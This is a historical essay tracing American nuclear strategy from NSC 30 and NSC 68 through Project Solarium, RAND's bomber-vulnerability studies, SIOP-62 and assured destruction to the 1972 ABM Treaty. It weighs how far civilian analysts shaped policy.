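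International control of atomic energy might have made such plans unnecessary. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities. The authority would inspect freely, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet government wanted the weapons banned first and refused to give up its veto. By May 1948 the commission had reported that further negotiation at its level would be useless.

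### Berlin and the decision not to decide

On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin, and the United States and Britain began to supply the city by air. On 10 September the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's committee of senior foreign policy and defence officials, submitted a paper known as NSC 30. *NSC-30*, from The President and the Bomb, places the paper in the wake of the airlift and considers it one of the first formal attempts, perhaps the very first, to set a policy on using nuclear weapons. But the secretary of the army had already asked the NSC in May, before the blockade, for a position on starting atomic warfare if war came.

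The National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare* recommended that the armed forces prepare to use atomic weapons and that the president alone decide whether to do so. It advised against deciding in advance whether or when to use them. The staff reasoned that nobody could foresee the circumstances of a future war, and that a debate might put a moral question before the American public too early. They also reasoned that if Soviet officials learned Washington was even considering restraint, this might provoke the attack the United States wanted to prevent. The failure of the talks on international control gave the staff another reason to reject any limits that the Soviet Union did not share.

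This was already deterrence, but Brodie wanted to prevent an atomic attack by making it likely that the victim would retaliate in kind, while the NSC staff wanted to prevent a Soviet invasion of Western Europe by keeping open the possibility that the United States would use atomic weapons first. A threat of first use is harder to believe once the other side can retaliate.

Officials seem to have reviewed the paper in a hurry. Butterworth, in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Far Eastern Affairs*, complained that it had reached his office only a few hours before comments were due. Allen (1948), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, agreed with the paper but warned that the public might force a reluctant president to use the bomb, because Americans would refuse to accept casualties that a shorter war could avoid. The Foreign Relations of the United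 States' *1952 FRUS Staff Study* records that in June 1952 officials were still working out how the president would get advice on whether to use it. In the meantime, the lack of a decision favoured the existing war plans. The staff had said openly that, without a decision, the military "can and will" plan to exploit every capability.

### The Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in late August 1949, years before American officials expected it. Physicists had worked intermittently since 1941 on the idea of a hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb, in which an atomic explosion sets off a much larger one by fusion. Truman now had to decide whether to pursue it seriously. He appointed a special NSC committee that included Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense.

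Paul Nitze, a former Wall Street banker who ran the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, did much of Acheson's staff work. *NSC-68*, a chapter of a Nitze biography published by Cornell University Press, describes a long memorandum he sent Acheson on 17 January 1950. In it, Nitze proposed a study of the bomb's consequences that would start from the presumption that nuclear weapons should be used only in retaliation for an enemy's use of them. This was closer to Brodie's view than anything in the war plans was. On 31 January Truman approved work on the feasibility of a hydrogen bomb and ordered a re-examination of American objectives in peace and war, given that the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb and might build a hydrogen bomb too. Nitze led the review, but the finished paper dropped his presumption and kept the war plans' position on using atomic weapons.

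A crisis shaped the decision on the hydrogen bomb more than it had shaped the decision on NSC 30. The idea for the weapon was old, but the case for it in January 1950 depended on the Soviet atomic test. Nitze thought it would be disastrous if the United States chose not to build a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union then built one. That argument would have been much weaker before the test, when American officials still believed that a Soviet atomic bomb was years away.

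The United States set off its first full-scale thermonuclear device on 1 November 1952. The device released about 10 megatons, roughly 500 times the energy of a 1945 bomb. Murphy cites an official estimate that this was more than three times the energy of all the high explosives Allied aircraft dropped on Germany.

### NSC 68 before and after June 1950

Between February and April 1950, Nitze and a small team wrote the review that became NSC 68. Acheson had mentioned a paper of this kind to a White House consultant on 19 January, so work on it had apparently begun before Truman asked for it. NSC 68 presented the Cold War as a worldwide contest between freedom and slavery and called for a rapid build-up of the political, economic and military strength of the non-communist world. Nitze's team hoped that this would eventually change the Soviet system without a war.

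According to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, an atomic offensive would seriously damage Soviet war-making capacity, but even complete success was unlikely to make the Soviet Union sue for terms or keep its army out of Western Europe. The Harmon committee had been equally doubtful a year earlier. If atomic bombs could not stop a Soviet army, the United States and its allies needed larger armies of their own, so *NSC 68* was not primarily a nuclear strategy.

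The measures proposed in NSC-68 would be expensive. Defense Secretary Johnson had promised to keep defense spending to $13.5 billion, and Truman had earlier spoken of cutting it to between $5 billion and $7 billion (Nitze and Drew, 1994, *NSC-68*). Nitze therefore worked around Johnson. He restricted the paper's circulation, partly to keep it from Johnson, and won over representatives of the armed services. When Acheson and Nitze tried to brief Johnson on 22 March, he said he did not want to hear the conclusions and walked out. Nitze also left out any estimate of the cost. In 1953 he recalled that his group had in mind about $50 billion a year for the whole security effort, and that other officials would never have agreed to a paper containing that number. Acheson later said the paper's purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'".

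Truman received the paper on 7 April and did not approve it. On 12 April he sent it to the NSC with a request for specific programmes and their probable costs. On 25 June North Korea invaded South Korea, and Truman decided to intervene. He then asked Congress for money in instalments, including $10 billion that summer and $16.8 billion in December, after China had entered the war. The defence budget for the fiscal year 1951 reached $48.2 billion, more than three and a half times Johnson's ceiling. The Cornell University Press biography gives the corresponding changes in the forces:

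| | June 1950 | Plans of summer 1950 | Plans of December 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army personnel | 630,000 | 834,000 | about double the June figure |
| Navy combatant ships | 238 | 282 | about double the June figure |
| Air Force wings | 48 | 58 | about double the June figure |

From the dates alone, it appears that the plan was already finished when a war led to its enactment into law. The five tests mostly support that reading, with some complications.

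The idea existed before the Korean War. NSC 68 was complete 79 days before the invasion, and it had already reached the president. Parts of it were older. Nitze had tried without success to raise spending on the defence of other regions, and he had concluded from his work on the Pacific war that American weakness had provoked the attack on Pearl Harbor. But earlier shocks had also helped produce the plan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* (2004) lists the Berlin blockade, the Soviet atomic test and the communist victory in China among the events that had alarmed Truman by early 1950.

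Adoption took between a few weeks and six months, depending on which step counts as adoption. The first requests for money came in the summer, before the strategy had formal approval. Truman approved the paper's general approach on 30 September, 97 days after the invasion, but asked for more work on costs. He accepted the revised programmes on 14 December and declared a national emergency two days later. The largest request for money followed a second shock, China's intervention.

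Officials used the analysis, at least on paper. Truman's April request led to a first set of cost estimates in September and a revised set in December, both issued under NSC 68's number. Nitze also oversaw the new timetables for military spending, but neither Truman nor Acheson consulted him on the decision to fight in Korea. It is also doubtful how closely the programmes followed the paper's goals. Defense Department representatives repeatedly told Nitze, while he was drafting a later review, that their programme had never been designed to produce the position of strength that NSC papers called for.

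Historians can reasonably disagree about whether the Korean War changed the content of the strategy in NSC 68 or only secured the money for it. Those who hold the second view can point to NSC 68 itself, which states that the account of the Soviet threat in NSC 20/4, a paper of November 1948, "remains valid", as the Nuclear Museum's extract shows. Nitze and Drew do not consider the strategy itself a radical departure from the earlier paper. The eventual budget also came close to the $50 billion that Nitze said in 1953 he had wanted all along, though he already knew the budget by then and his figure covered more than defence. On this view, the war persuaded Congress and the president to pay for a strategy that the State Department had already designed.

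The case that the content of American strategy changed rests on what the government did. Before June 1950, American policy was to contain the Soviet Union cheaply, with economic aid and a small military establishment. In January Acheson had publicly placed Korea outside the American defensive perimeter, but in June American troops went to fight there. In September Truman committed himself to strengthening American forces in Europe. A strategy includes means as well as ends, and the means changed greatly. On balance, Korea did change American strategy, but most of the new direction came from a paper that officials had written before the war. That paper specified neither programmes nor costs, so the war and the bargaining that followed did much to determine their scale.

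Truman would probably not have more than tripled the defence budget in 1950 without North Korea's invasion of the South. He had just declined to approve NSC-68, his defence secretary opposed it, and Nitze expected to need a political campaign to get the money. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* says the report initially seemed destined to be forgotten. The nuclear part of the build-up depended less on Korea. Truman had approved work on the hydrogen bomb almost five months before the invasion, and technical advances were making bombs smaller and much quicker to produce, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. Without the war, the United States would probably still have built a large nuclear arsenal but had far fewer soldiers.

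Even with the money approved, American leaders had not agreed on what they would try to achieve in a nuclear war. In August 1950 the Joint Chiefs complained that neither NSC 20/4 nor NSC 68 gave them clear objectives for a global war. Nitze's staff drafted a paper, NSC 79, with three possible aims: American dominance, world government or a balance of power. Acheson stopped the work because he thought it would leak and do great damage.

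### Project Solarium

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, he thought that Truman had first cut defence dangerously and then spent too much in a rush. He wanted a strategy that the country could sustain for decades. Lettow's *U.S. National Security Strategy* gives the most favourable account of his planning. The NSC met about once a week and spent much of its first year on strategy. A planning board drew members from across the government, and Eisenhower told them to look for the best solution to a problem rather than a compromise between departments.

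In the summer of 1953 he had three teams of experts from inside and outside government each argue for a different approach to the Soviet Union, in an exercise called Project Solarium:

- Task Force A, under the diplomat George Kennan, had to defend a refined version of existing policy. The United States would maintain adequate forces over a long period, strengthen its allies and exploit Soviet weaknesses by political and economic means, on the assumption that Soviet power would decline. The team judged the risk of war to be low.
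- Task Force B had to argue for drawing a line around the Soviet bloc and treating any advance across it as a cause of general war. Its members ruled out preventive war but wanted constant readiness to fight and win if the Soviet Union crossed the line.
- Task Force C had to argue for weakening the Soviet bloc actively, at greater risk. Its members proposed an aggressive programme meant to end the communist threat by about 1965.

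The teams presented their cases to Eisenhower and his advisers in July. Council members could not agree on where the line in Task Force B's plan would run in Indochina or Afghanistan, or on what to do if a country beyond it elected a communist government. They also largely rejected using direct force or overt subversion to free countries already under communist rule. The planning board combined what it considered the best elements of the teams' proposals with its review of Truman's policies, and Eisenhower approved the result, NSC 162/2, on 30 October 1953.

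In NSC 162/2 the council called for strong alliances, continued pressure on Soviet weaknesses and a military posture emphasising the ability to inflict massive damage in retaliation. It also said that in a war the United States would consider nuclear weapons to be as available for use as other munitions. In 1948 the NSC staff had advised against any such decision.

No single shock explains this change. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, after the task forces had reported. Solarium is therefore better evidence for deliberate planning than NSC 68, and officials still treat it as a model. Libby (2025), in *"Best Practices" in Crafting National Security Strategy*, quotes a former ambassador who compares the Pentagon's strategy review at the end of the Cold War to both Solarium and NSC 68.

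The task forces' contribution is less clear. Eisenhower had campaigned on cutting the defence budget, and he wanted lower taxes and a balanced budget. In his first months in office, he and Dulles were already signalling a "new look" at nuclear weapons that they thought would save billions. The British chiefs of staff had recommended a similar shift toward nuclear deterrence in a 1952 strategy paper. During the drafting in October, the council relied increasingly on nuclear weapons to make up for cuts elsewhere in the armed forces. This reliance, the new policy's best-known feature, thus seems to have come more from budget concerns than from anything Kennan's team or the other two proposed. Even Lettow considers it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the process arrived at the strategy Eisenhower had in mind from the start.

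Lettow replies that Solarium still tested the president's assumptions and gave those who would carry out the strategy a common understanding of it. Some evidence suggests that it also changed minds. George Humphrey, the treasury secretary, began with a hard line on spending, but his colleagues gradually persuaded him that the country needed to spend more over the long run. Solarium probably contributed most by eliminating options. Afterward, an official who wanted to roll back Soviet power by force had to reopen a question that the president had heard argued at length and had largely settled.

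Murphy thinks the process was muddled, a term he borrows from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials cannot compare every option against every value, so they "muddle through" by considering a few policies close to the present one. Murphy adds that nobody had experience of nuclear war, so Eisenhower's advisers fell back on seeking superiority and victory, which had worked in conventional war. Early in 1953 they feared an "unbearable stalemate" once both sides could retaliate. Murphy thinks they should have welcomed the stalemate. All three task forces assumed that the United States needed nuclear superiority and had to be able to win a general war. None argued for a smaller force that could survive an attack and punish the attacker.

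Murphy's best point is that the choice of options was narrow, and Brodie's essay strengthens it because the missing alternative had been in print for seven years. Lettow's praise for the procedure does not answer this criticism, since an orderly process can still leave out an important possibility.

Murphy's larger claim, that the policy was irrational, is less convincing. He judges the officials of 1953 mainly by theories that scholars developed decades later, and sometimes treats their failure to reach the same conclusion as proof that they had not thought properly. The officials also had to protect Western Europe from a much larger Soviet army. A small force kept for retaliation might deter a nuclear attack on American cities without persuading anyone that the United States would use it to save Germany. Murphy acknowledges that protecting allies is harder, but he does not show that his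 preferred force could have done it in 1953. He also classes the new policy as deterrence by denial, which convinces an attacker that the attack will fail. A threat of massive retaliatory damage looks much more like deterrence by punishment, the kind he favours.

### Massive retaliation

John Foster Dulles presented the policy publicly on 12 January 1954, in a speech to the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. He said the United States would answer aggression at times and places of its own choosing, with all the weapons it had. Newspapers and critics soon called this "massive retaliation". The name fits the speech better than the strategy, since NSC 162/2 had also provided for alliances, forces stationed abroad and political pressure.

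Nitze was in the audience and was appalled. In a memorandum to friends, quoted in Cornell University Press' *No Exile*, he pointed out that the United States' practical monopoly on deliverable atomic bombs had not prevented the attack on South Korea in June 1950. He thought a threat to answer every local war with nuclear weapons would not be believed, and that the policy would take money from the conventional forces that might deter such wars. He compared it to refusing to pay for a police force because one could always burn the town down. Nitze was a partisan critic who hoped for office under a Democratic president, but his was the main objection to the policy for the rest of the decade.

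Dulles and Nitze drew different lessons from the Korean War. Nitze concluded that the United States needed larger conventional forces because nuclear weapons had failed to deter a limited attack, while Dulles concluded that it should not have to fight another such war on its enemies' terms.

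## How much of nuclear strategy did the civilian analysts make?

Dulles's policy of massive retaliation assumed that American bombers would survive long enough to take off. In April 1954, three months after his speech, four analysts at RAND concluded in a secret report that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy most of the bombers on the ground. Albert Wohlstetter, who led the study, was a mathematical logician whose previous job had been with a maker of prefabricated houses. Admirers of the civilian strategists often start with this report because outsiders seem to have noticed something basic that the generals had missed.

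### The air base study

In 1951 Air Force headquarters asked RAND how Strategic Air Command should base its bombers overseas. The command's main bomber, the B-47, could attack a target about 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. Soviet targets lay from 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from bases in the United States. The Air Force therefore planned to keep most of its roughly 1,600 B-47s at home in peacetime and fly nearly all of them to about 70 overseas bases once a war began.

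Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, a report usually known by its number, R-266, compared four ways of operating the same aircraft:

- from overseas bases close to the Soviet Union
- from overseas bases farther back
- from the United States, with tanker aircraft refuelling the bombers in flight
- from the United States, with the bombers landing overseas only to refuel

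The civilian analysts used systems analysis, which compares whole military options by cost and effect under stated assumptions. They priced entire campaigns, including the tankers, the base defences and the bombers that would be lost to Soviet attacks, to find which option would destroy a given set of Soviet targets for the least money.

Refuelling bombers in the air was very expensive. Reaching a target 3,600 miles away cost three times as much as reaching one within the B-47's own range, and reaching one 5,200 miles away cost ten times as much. A campaign to destroy 80 percent of a set of Soviet industrial targets cost more than three times as much with air refuelling as with ground refuelling. Forward bases avoided this expense but put the bombers within easy reach of Soviet aircraft. Five-sixths of the planned overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar gave little warning,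 and a single medium-sized atomic bomb would destroy or seriously damage at least 80 percent of the aircraft on a typical base.

Bombers in the United States were also vulnerable. With the defences planned for 1956, a single Soviet strike using 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers. If crews had enough warning to fly them away, losses would fall below 20 percent. Wohlstetter and colleagues therefore preferred to keep the bombers in the United States, improve the warning, and use overseas bases only for refuelling. A bomber would spend two or three hours at a base near Soviet territory, and there would be more bases than the traffic required, so an attacker would usually hit an empty one.

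Air Force officers reasonably objected that bombers based near their targets can fly more often. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, had considered figures in which an overseas force made more than two and a half times as many strikes as the same force flying from home. R-266 argues that refuelling on the ground was cheap enough for SAC to send every available bomber at once, so the campaign would take no longer.

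The vulnerability figures show why the number of weapons that survive matters more than the number a country owns. A force of 1,600 bombers would have 320 left after losing 80 percent, but 1,280 left after losing 20 percent. To have 1,280 left after losing 80 percent, the Air Force would have to start with 6,400. Protection can be worth buying even when it means owning fewer aircraft. One set of overseas base improvements raised the cost of each bomber by 30 percent but lowered the cost of each surviving bomber by 35 percent, which implies that the share surviving doubled. If a budget buys 100 unprotected bombers and 20 survive, the same money buys 77 protected ones, of which about 31 survive.

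The study's effect on the Air Force is harder to establish. General Hoyt Vandenberg, its chief of staff, asked RAND in 1952 to speed up the work, and the analysts briefed it widely before they published the full report. By then the Air Force had adopted refuelling bases for some of its B-47 wings and used a similar method for its heavy bombers. Wohlstetter and colleagues attributed the changes to the growing Soviet stockpile, though their briefings may have contributed.

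The Air Force was slower to protect the bombers at home. In RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), the analysts still expected a sensibly planned surprise attack to prevent any sizeable retaliation. They recommended about fifty measures, costing roughly 5 percent of planned spending on SAC and its defence. High-level war games had been more reassuring, but their designers had assumed that SAC would receive warning, whereas a real attacker would fly around or under the radar. In 1959 RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* still recommended that SAC disperse its B-47s and keep some B-52s in the air.

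SAC's commanders were less worried because Curtis LeMay, who led the command until 1957, expected to attack first if he saw Soviet bombers preparing. The RAND analysts thought an American president would need too much time and consultation to order such an attack. A large but unprotected SAC would also give the Soviet Union an overwhelming reason to strike first, since the Soviets could win only by doing so.

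R-266 changed how SAC might survive to carry out its attack, but it kept Soviet industry as the target. Wohlstetter and his colleagues judged each base system by how cheaply it could destroy that industry. Destroying an enemy's industry was the same task that air planners had set themselves in 1941.

### From surviving bombers to stability

Wohlstetter presented the argument to the public in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) began by noting that the shock of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957, had almost worn off, leaving slightly faster production of bombers and missiles, some enthusiasm for space travel and more interest in teaching mathematics. Defence policy had nearly returned to its earlier assumptions, including the belief that deterrence follows automatically once both sides have nuclear weapons. He argued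 instead that maintaining deterrence would take "urgent and continuing US effort" (quoted in The Defense Post, 2024).

In his account, a retaliatory force has to clear six hurdles. It must operate safely in peacetime at an affordable cost, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences, and destroy targets that the enemy has tried to protect. If a weapon has a 70 percent chance of clearing each of the last five, its chance of clearing all five is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent. Doubling the number of weapons does not improve that percentage, and an attacker can concentrate on whichever hurdle the force looks least able to clear.

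The argument was sound, but it depended on the Soviet Union having a force capable of such an attack. In September 1961 American intelligence officials estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, far fewer than they had feared. The balance was probably less delicate in 1959 than Wohlstetter thought, at least for the United States.

Airmen found the article useful for their own purposes. A comment in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* cited Wohlstetter to support an "overwhelming — not marginal" deterrent. But RAND's analysts had said in 1956 that their work could not settle how many B-52s to buy. Wohlstetter also had to explain, in the magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, that he considered overseas bases indispensable. He told the magazine's readers that a force able to blunt a badly executed attack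 might look like preparation for a first strike, unless the country also had a very strong second-strike capability.

Thomas Schelling, an economist at Harvard who had worked at RAND, turned this concern about appearances into a general theory. He compared the superpowers to a householder and a burglar who meet in the dark, each holding a gun. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fire because he thinks the other is about to. The danger depends on how much each would gain by shooting first.

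Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose a country would suffer 100 units of damage if it were struck first, 40 if it struck first, because it would destroy many enemy weapons before launch, and none if there were peace. Striking first minimises its expected damage once it thinks the chance of an attack is above 40 percent. If the enemy's weapons are so well protected that the country would still suffer 95 units after striking first, the chance has to exceed 95 percent. A false alarm is then much less likely to start a war. Schelling was particularly worried about such wars, and complained in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that novelists had described them more explicitly than analysts had.

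A nuclear balance is stable if neither side can gain much by attacking first, so each country should want the other's retaliatory weapons to be safe as well as its own. This is a strange conclusion for an air force, whose officers spend much of their time looking for ways to destroy enemy weapons. Schelling and Morton Halperin developed the idea's implications for arms control in a short book, and the Kennedy administration received copies within weeks of taking office.

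But Schelling did not think governments should always make nuclear war less likely. He also wrote about how they could win concessions by deliberately creating a shared risk of war, as the historian Francis Gavin points out in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling advised Kennedy to think of nuclear strikes as signals of resolve. Gavin quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who describes a "basic tension" in the thinking of all the leading strategists. They considered all-out nuclear war absurd, but wanted to use the threat of it to protect allies and achieve other political goals. Even a president who accepted all their work would still have had to decide whether to reduce the risk of war or exploit it.

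### The first integrated war plan

While Schelling was developing his theory, officers in Omaha were preparing a war plan that drew on almost none of it. The Air Force and the Navy had been making separate nuclear war plans that assigned weapons to many of the same targets. In August 1960 Thomas Gates, Eisenhower's last defense secretary, created a joint staff at SAC headquarters to combine the plans. The staff produced SIOP-62, which the Joint Chiefs approved in December and which took effect in April 1961.

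With enough time to prepare, American forces would have sent more than 3,200 nuclear weapons to about 1,050 aiming points in the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. The journalist Fred Kaplan puts the projected deaths in the Soviet Union and China at about 285 million. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who worked on the war plans, later recalled an official figure of 325 million within six months, with many more in neighbouring countries. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, asked whether the attack could leave out China if China was not in the war. SAC's commander, Thomas Power, replied that it could, but that this would badly disrupt the plan.

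In *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), the historian David Alan Rosenberg used declassified records to explain how such a plan came about. In 1950 the Joint Chiefs gave SAC three tasks: destroying Soviet nuclear forces, slowing a Soviet advance into Western Europe, and wrecking Soviet industry. LeMay objected to targets such as isolated power stations and preferred industry in cities, where a bomb that missed its target would still hit something of value. He abandoned much of the careful target selection of the 1930s but kept its goal of destroying an industrial economy.

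SAC and its intelligence officers then identified more and more targets. More targets justified requests for more weapons, and a bigger stockpile allowed planners to cover targets they had left out. The stockpile grew from about 1,000 weapons in 1953 to about 18,000 in 1960. Eisenhower approved the production but exercised little control over the detailed targeting.

Planners also needed more weapons because they wanted to be highly certain of destroying each target. If each weapon has a 60 percent chance of reaching and destroying its target, a planner who wants a 75 percent chance of success needs two weapons, while one who wants 97 percent needs four. Such requirements can produce an enormous attack even if no officer wants one. The planners also counted mainly blast damage and largely ignored fire and fallout, so they assigned many targets more explosive power than any broader measure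 of damage would have required.

In November 1960 Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to inspect the work on SIOP-62. Kistiakowsky reported that the plan would cause a great deal of unnecessary destruction. Eisenhower told an aide that the findings frightened him, but he left the plan to his successor. SIOP-62 is strong evidence of the influence of organisational routine, since it went into force even though the president, his science adviser and a member of the Joint Chiefs all disliked parts of it. But routine does not explain everything, because Eisenhower's choice to rely on nuclear weapons to save money gave SAC its funding and its central place in American defence.

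### Sparing cities, then threatening them

Some RAND analysts did question the targets. William Kaufmann, a political scientist who had criticised massive retaliation in 1954, proposed that the United States attack Soviet military forces first, avoid cities, and keep a protected force in reserve. Soviet leaders would then have a reason to spare American cities, because that force could still destroy Soviet cities. The plan combined counterforce targeting with a kind of bargaining during the war.

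Kaufmann briefed McNamara, the new defense secretary, in February 1961 and later drafted much of McNamara's May 1962 speech to the NATO allies. McNamara delivered a public version at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor that June. Analysts also helped write the guidance for SIOP-63, the war plan that reduced the share of weapons aimed at cities and industry. Few other ideas in this history can be traced so closely from a research institute to a defense secretary, a public speech and a war plan.

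The Air Force had its own reasons to help. It had sponsored Kaufmann's work, and Soviet bases were already high on the Strategic Air Command's target lists. Kaufmann added the option of holding back attacks on cities. The Air Force wanted more weapons and could accept the new policy without giving up much of the old one.

The policy soon met several objections. European officials disliked McNamara's attack on small independent nuclear forces, which he called dangerous and prone to obsolescence. Soviet commentators said that the Americans were preparing a first strike, a natural suspicion because attacking missile silos is most useful before the missiles have been launched. Sparing cities would also require Soviet leaders to recognise that an attack was restrained while hundreds of warheads were exploding on their territory. In addition, the Air Force kept using the policy to justify larger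 forces.

A study by a serving officer gave McNamara another argument against his earlier policy. Harold Brown, then the Pentagon's head of research, asked Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general, to compare every way of limiting damage to the United States, including missile defences, fallout shelters and attacks on Soviet weapons. Kent found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such measures by enlarging its attack, at lower cost. Kent's memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, credits the study with shifting policy toward a secure second strike. This probably overstates its influence, because Kent finished the main paper in January 1964, a month after the date usually given for McNamara's switch, and McNamara's doubts went back to 1962. The study better explains why he never returned to the earlier policy. It also complicates the story about civilian analysts, because Kent was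 a general.

McNamara replaced the policy with assured destruction. In January 1968 he gave Congress estimates of what different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do if they reached the Soviet Union in 1972. The last column follows from his figures by subtraction.

| Megatons delivered | Deaths (millions) | Share of population | Industry destroyed | Extra deaths per added 100 megatons (millions) |
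|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% | 37 |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% | 15 |
| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% | 11 |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% | 5.5 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44% | 77% | 3.3 |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% | 1.8 |

The first warheads would hit the largest cities, so each later one would have fewer people and factories left to hit. Two hundred megatons were enough to meet McNamara's standard of killing 20 to 25 percent of the population and destroying half of industry. Doubling the attack from 400 to 800 megatons would kill another 22 million people but destroy only one more percentage point of industry, and going beyond 800 would destroy practically no more. Alain Enthoven, a former RAND economist who ran McNamara's systems analysis office, could therefore defend a limit of about 400 delivered megatons, beyond which further spending bought little.

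The table estimates damage to Soviet cities, but it doesn't show how much damage would have deterred Soviet leaders. The prospect of losing Moscow alone might have deterred them, or they might have believed that they could evacuate their cities. McNamara's staff chose a level of destruction mainly by finding where the curve flattened, and then treated that level as sufficient for deterrence. This was a sensible way to set a budget, but a much weaker basis for judging what would prevent a war.

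### The treaty on missile defence

The most surprising implication of the theory of stability was that a country should agree to leave its own cities largely undefended against missiles. Suppose a missile defence can stop 80 incoming warheads. It makes little difference against an attack by 1,000 warheads. But if its owner strikes first and leaves the enemy with only 100, the defence can stop most of the retaliation. Such a system helps an attacker much more than a victim, so the other side will probably build more weapons to overcome it.

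McNamara made a version of this argument to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, in June 1967. Kosygin was unpersuaded and thought it wrong to object to weapons that protected people. In September McNamara explained in a speech why a large defence against Soviet missiles would be futile, then announced a smaller system, Sentinel, to protect against China. He considered Sentinel unwise, but his analysis had not prevented it. President Johnson was under pressure from the Joint Chiefs and Congress, and he expected Republicans to accuse him of leaving the country undefended.

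Richard Nixon redirected the missile-defence system in 1969 to protect missile silos and renamed it Safeguard. By then residents near several cities were protesting against nuclear-armed interceptors in their neighbourhoods, and scientists were telling Congress that the system would not work. In August the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment that would have stopped it. Congress later refused to pay for Safeguard's planned defences for the wider country. Wohlstetter testified in favour of the system, arguing that defending missiles made a second strike more secure, so both sides in the Senate debate could appeal to the theory of stability.

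In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two defence sites with 100 interceptors at each. The Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. The preamble said that limiting defences would help curb the race in offensive weapons and reduce the risk of war. This was almost the same argument the analysts had made, which is good evidence that their theory mattered.

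But Nixon hated the theory of mutual assured destruction and considered it naive, according to research by James Cameron that Gavin cites in *Rethinking the Bomb*. The United States was losing a war in Vietnam, defence money was short, and Congress was unlikely to fund a full missile defence. A treaty allowed Nixon to trade a programme he might not get for limits on Soviet forces. On this account, he signed because of the Senate and the budget, and the theory gave both governments a respectable way to describe the bargain.

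Cost and theory were not entirely separate. Senators thought missile defence was poor value partly because Kent and others had found that offence was cheaper. Analysts thus influenced the treaty in part through an argument about money, which could persuade people who had no interest in Schelling's theory.

American military spending after 1972 supports Gavin's reading of Nixon's motives. The United States accepted rough equality in numbers but spent heavily on more accurate missiles, on tracking Soviet submarines and on the intelligence needed to find mobile launchers. These capabilities could help it attack Soviet nuclear forces, and Soviet leaders doubted that they could keep a secure second strike indefinitely. Gavin concludes that American governments never permanently stopped seeking superiority. He may infer too much intention from the weapons, since technical progress and the services'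 usual preferences could explain some of them. Either explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that Washington had embraced mutual vulnerability.

### Whose strategy was it?

Many scholars and former officials believe, according to Gavin's *Beyond Deterrence*, that a small group of deterrence theorists shaped both how people think about nuclear war and how policymakers planned for it. They have good evidence. Before the 1950s few officials distinguished between a first and a second strike, and by 1970 most discussions of nuclear policy started with that distinction. Several analysts also took government posts under McNamara, where they could influence policy directly instead of only through reports. Charles Hitch, who had hired Wohlstetter at RAND, became the Pentagon's comptroller. Henry Rowen, who co-wrote R-266, and Enthoven also held senior jobs.

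The historian Bruce Kuklick is the most sceptical. In *Blind Oracles* (2006) he argues that strategic intellectuals mostly supplied justifications for decisions politicians had made for other reasons. McNamara's move from sparing cities to threatening them within about two years fits this argument, because analysts provided a rationale for each position. Kuklick's view also explains how Nixon could sign a treaty based on a theory he despised.

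Justifications can have effects of their own, though, so Kuklick's position is harder to sustain as a complete account. Once McNamara had told Congress that 400 delivered megatons were enough, the Air Force had to argue against a published standard if it wanted thousands more missiles. He may have adopted the standard because he already wanted to limit the force, but the limit would have been harder to defend without it.

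Trachtenberg takes the strategists' ideas more seriously than Kuklick does, but objects that they pointed in opposite directions, so nobody could derive a policy from them. In *A Constructed Peace* (1999), he also argues that the confrontation in Europe eased in 1963 mainly because the great powers had reached a political understanding about Germany and Berlin. If so, the most dangerous phase of the Cold War ended before McNamara announced assured destruction and nine years before the ABM Treaty.

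Gavin mainly criticizes how historians have used the theory. He thinks they have merged three histories: how people thought about nuclear weapons, what governments did with them, and how world politics developed after 1945. Theorists worked out what states ought to do, and later writers treated those conclusions as explanations of what states had done. Separating these histories makes much of the disagreement about the analysts' influence easier to resolve.

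The favourable view of the civilian analysts is largely right about the history of ideas. Wohlstetter turned Brodie's general point about protecting the retaliatory force into measurable problems, and Schelling explained why the safety of the other side's weapons mattered too. Civilians wrote most of the theory that people still read, though Kent's work shows that it was not purely civilian.

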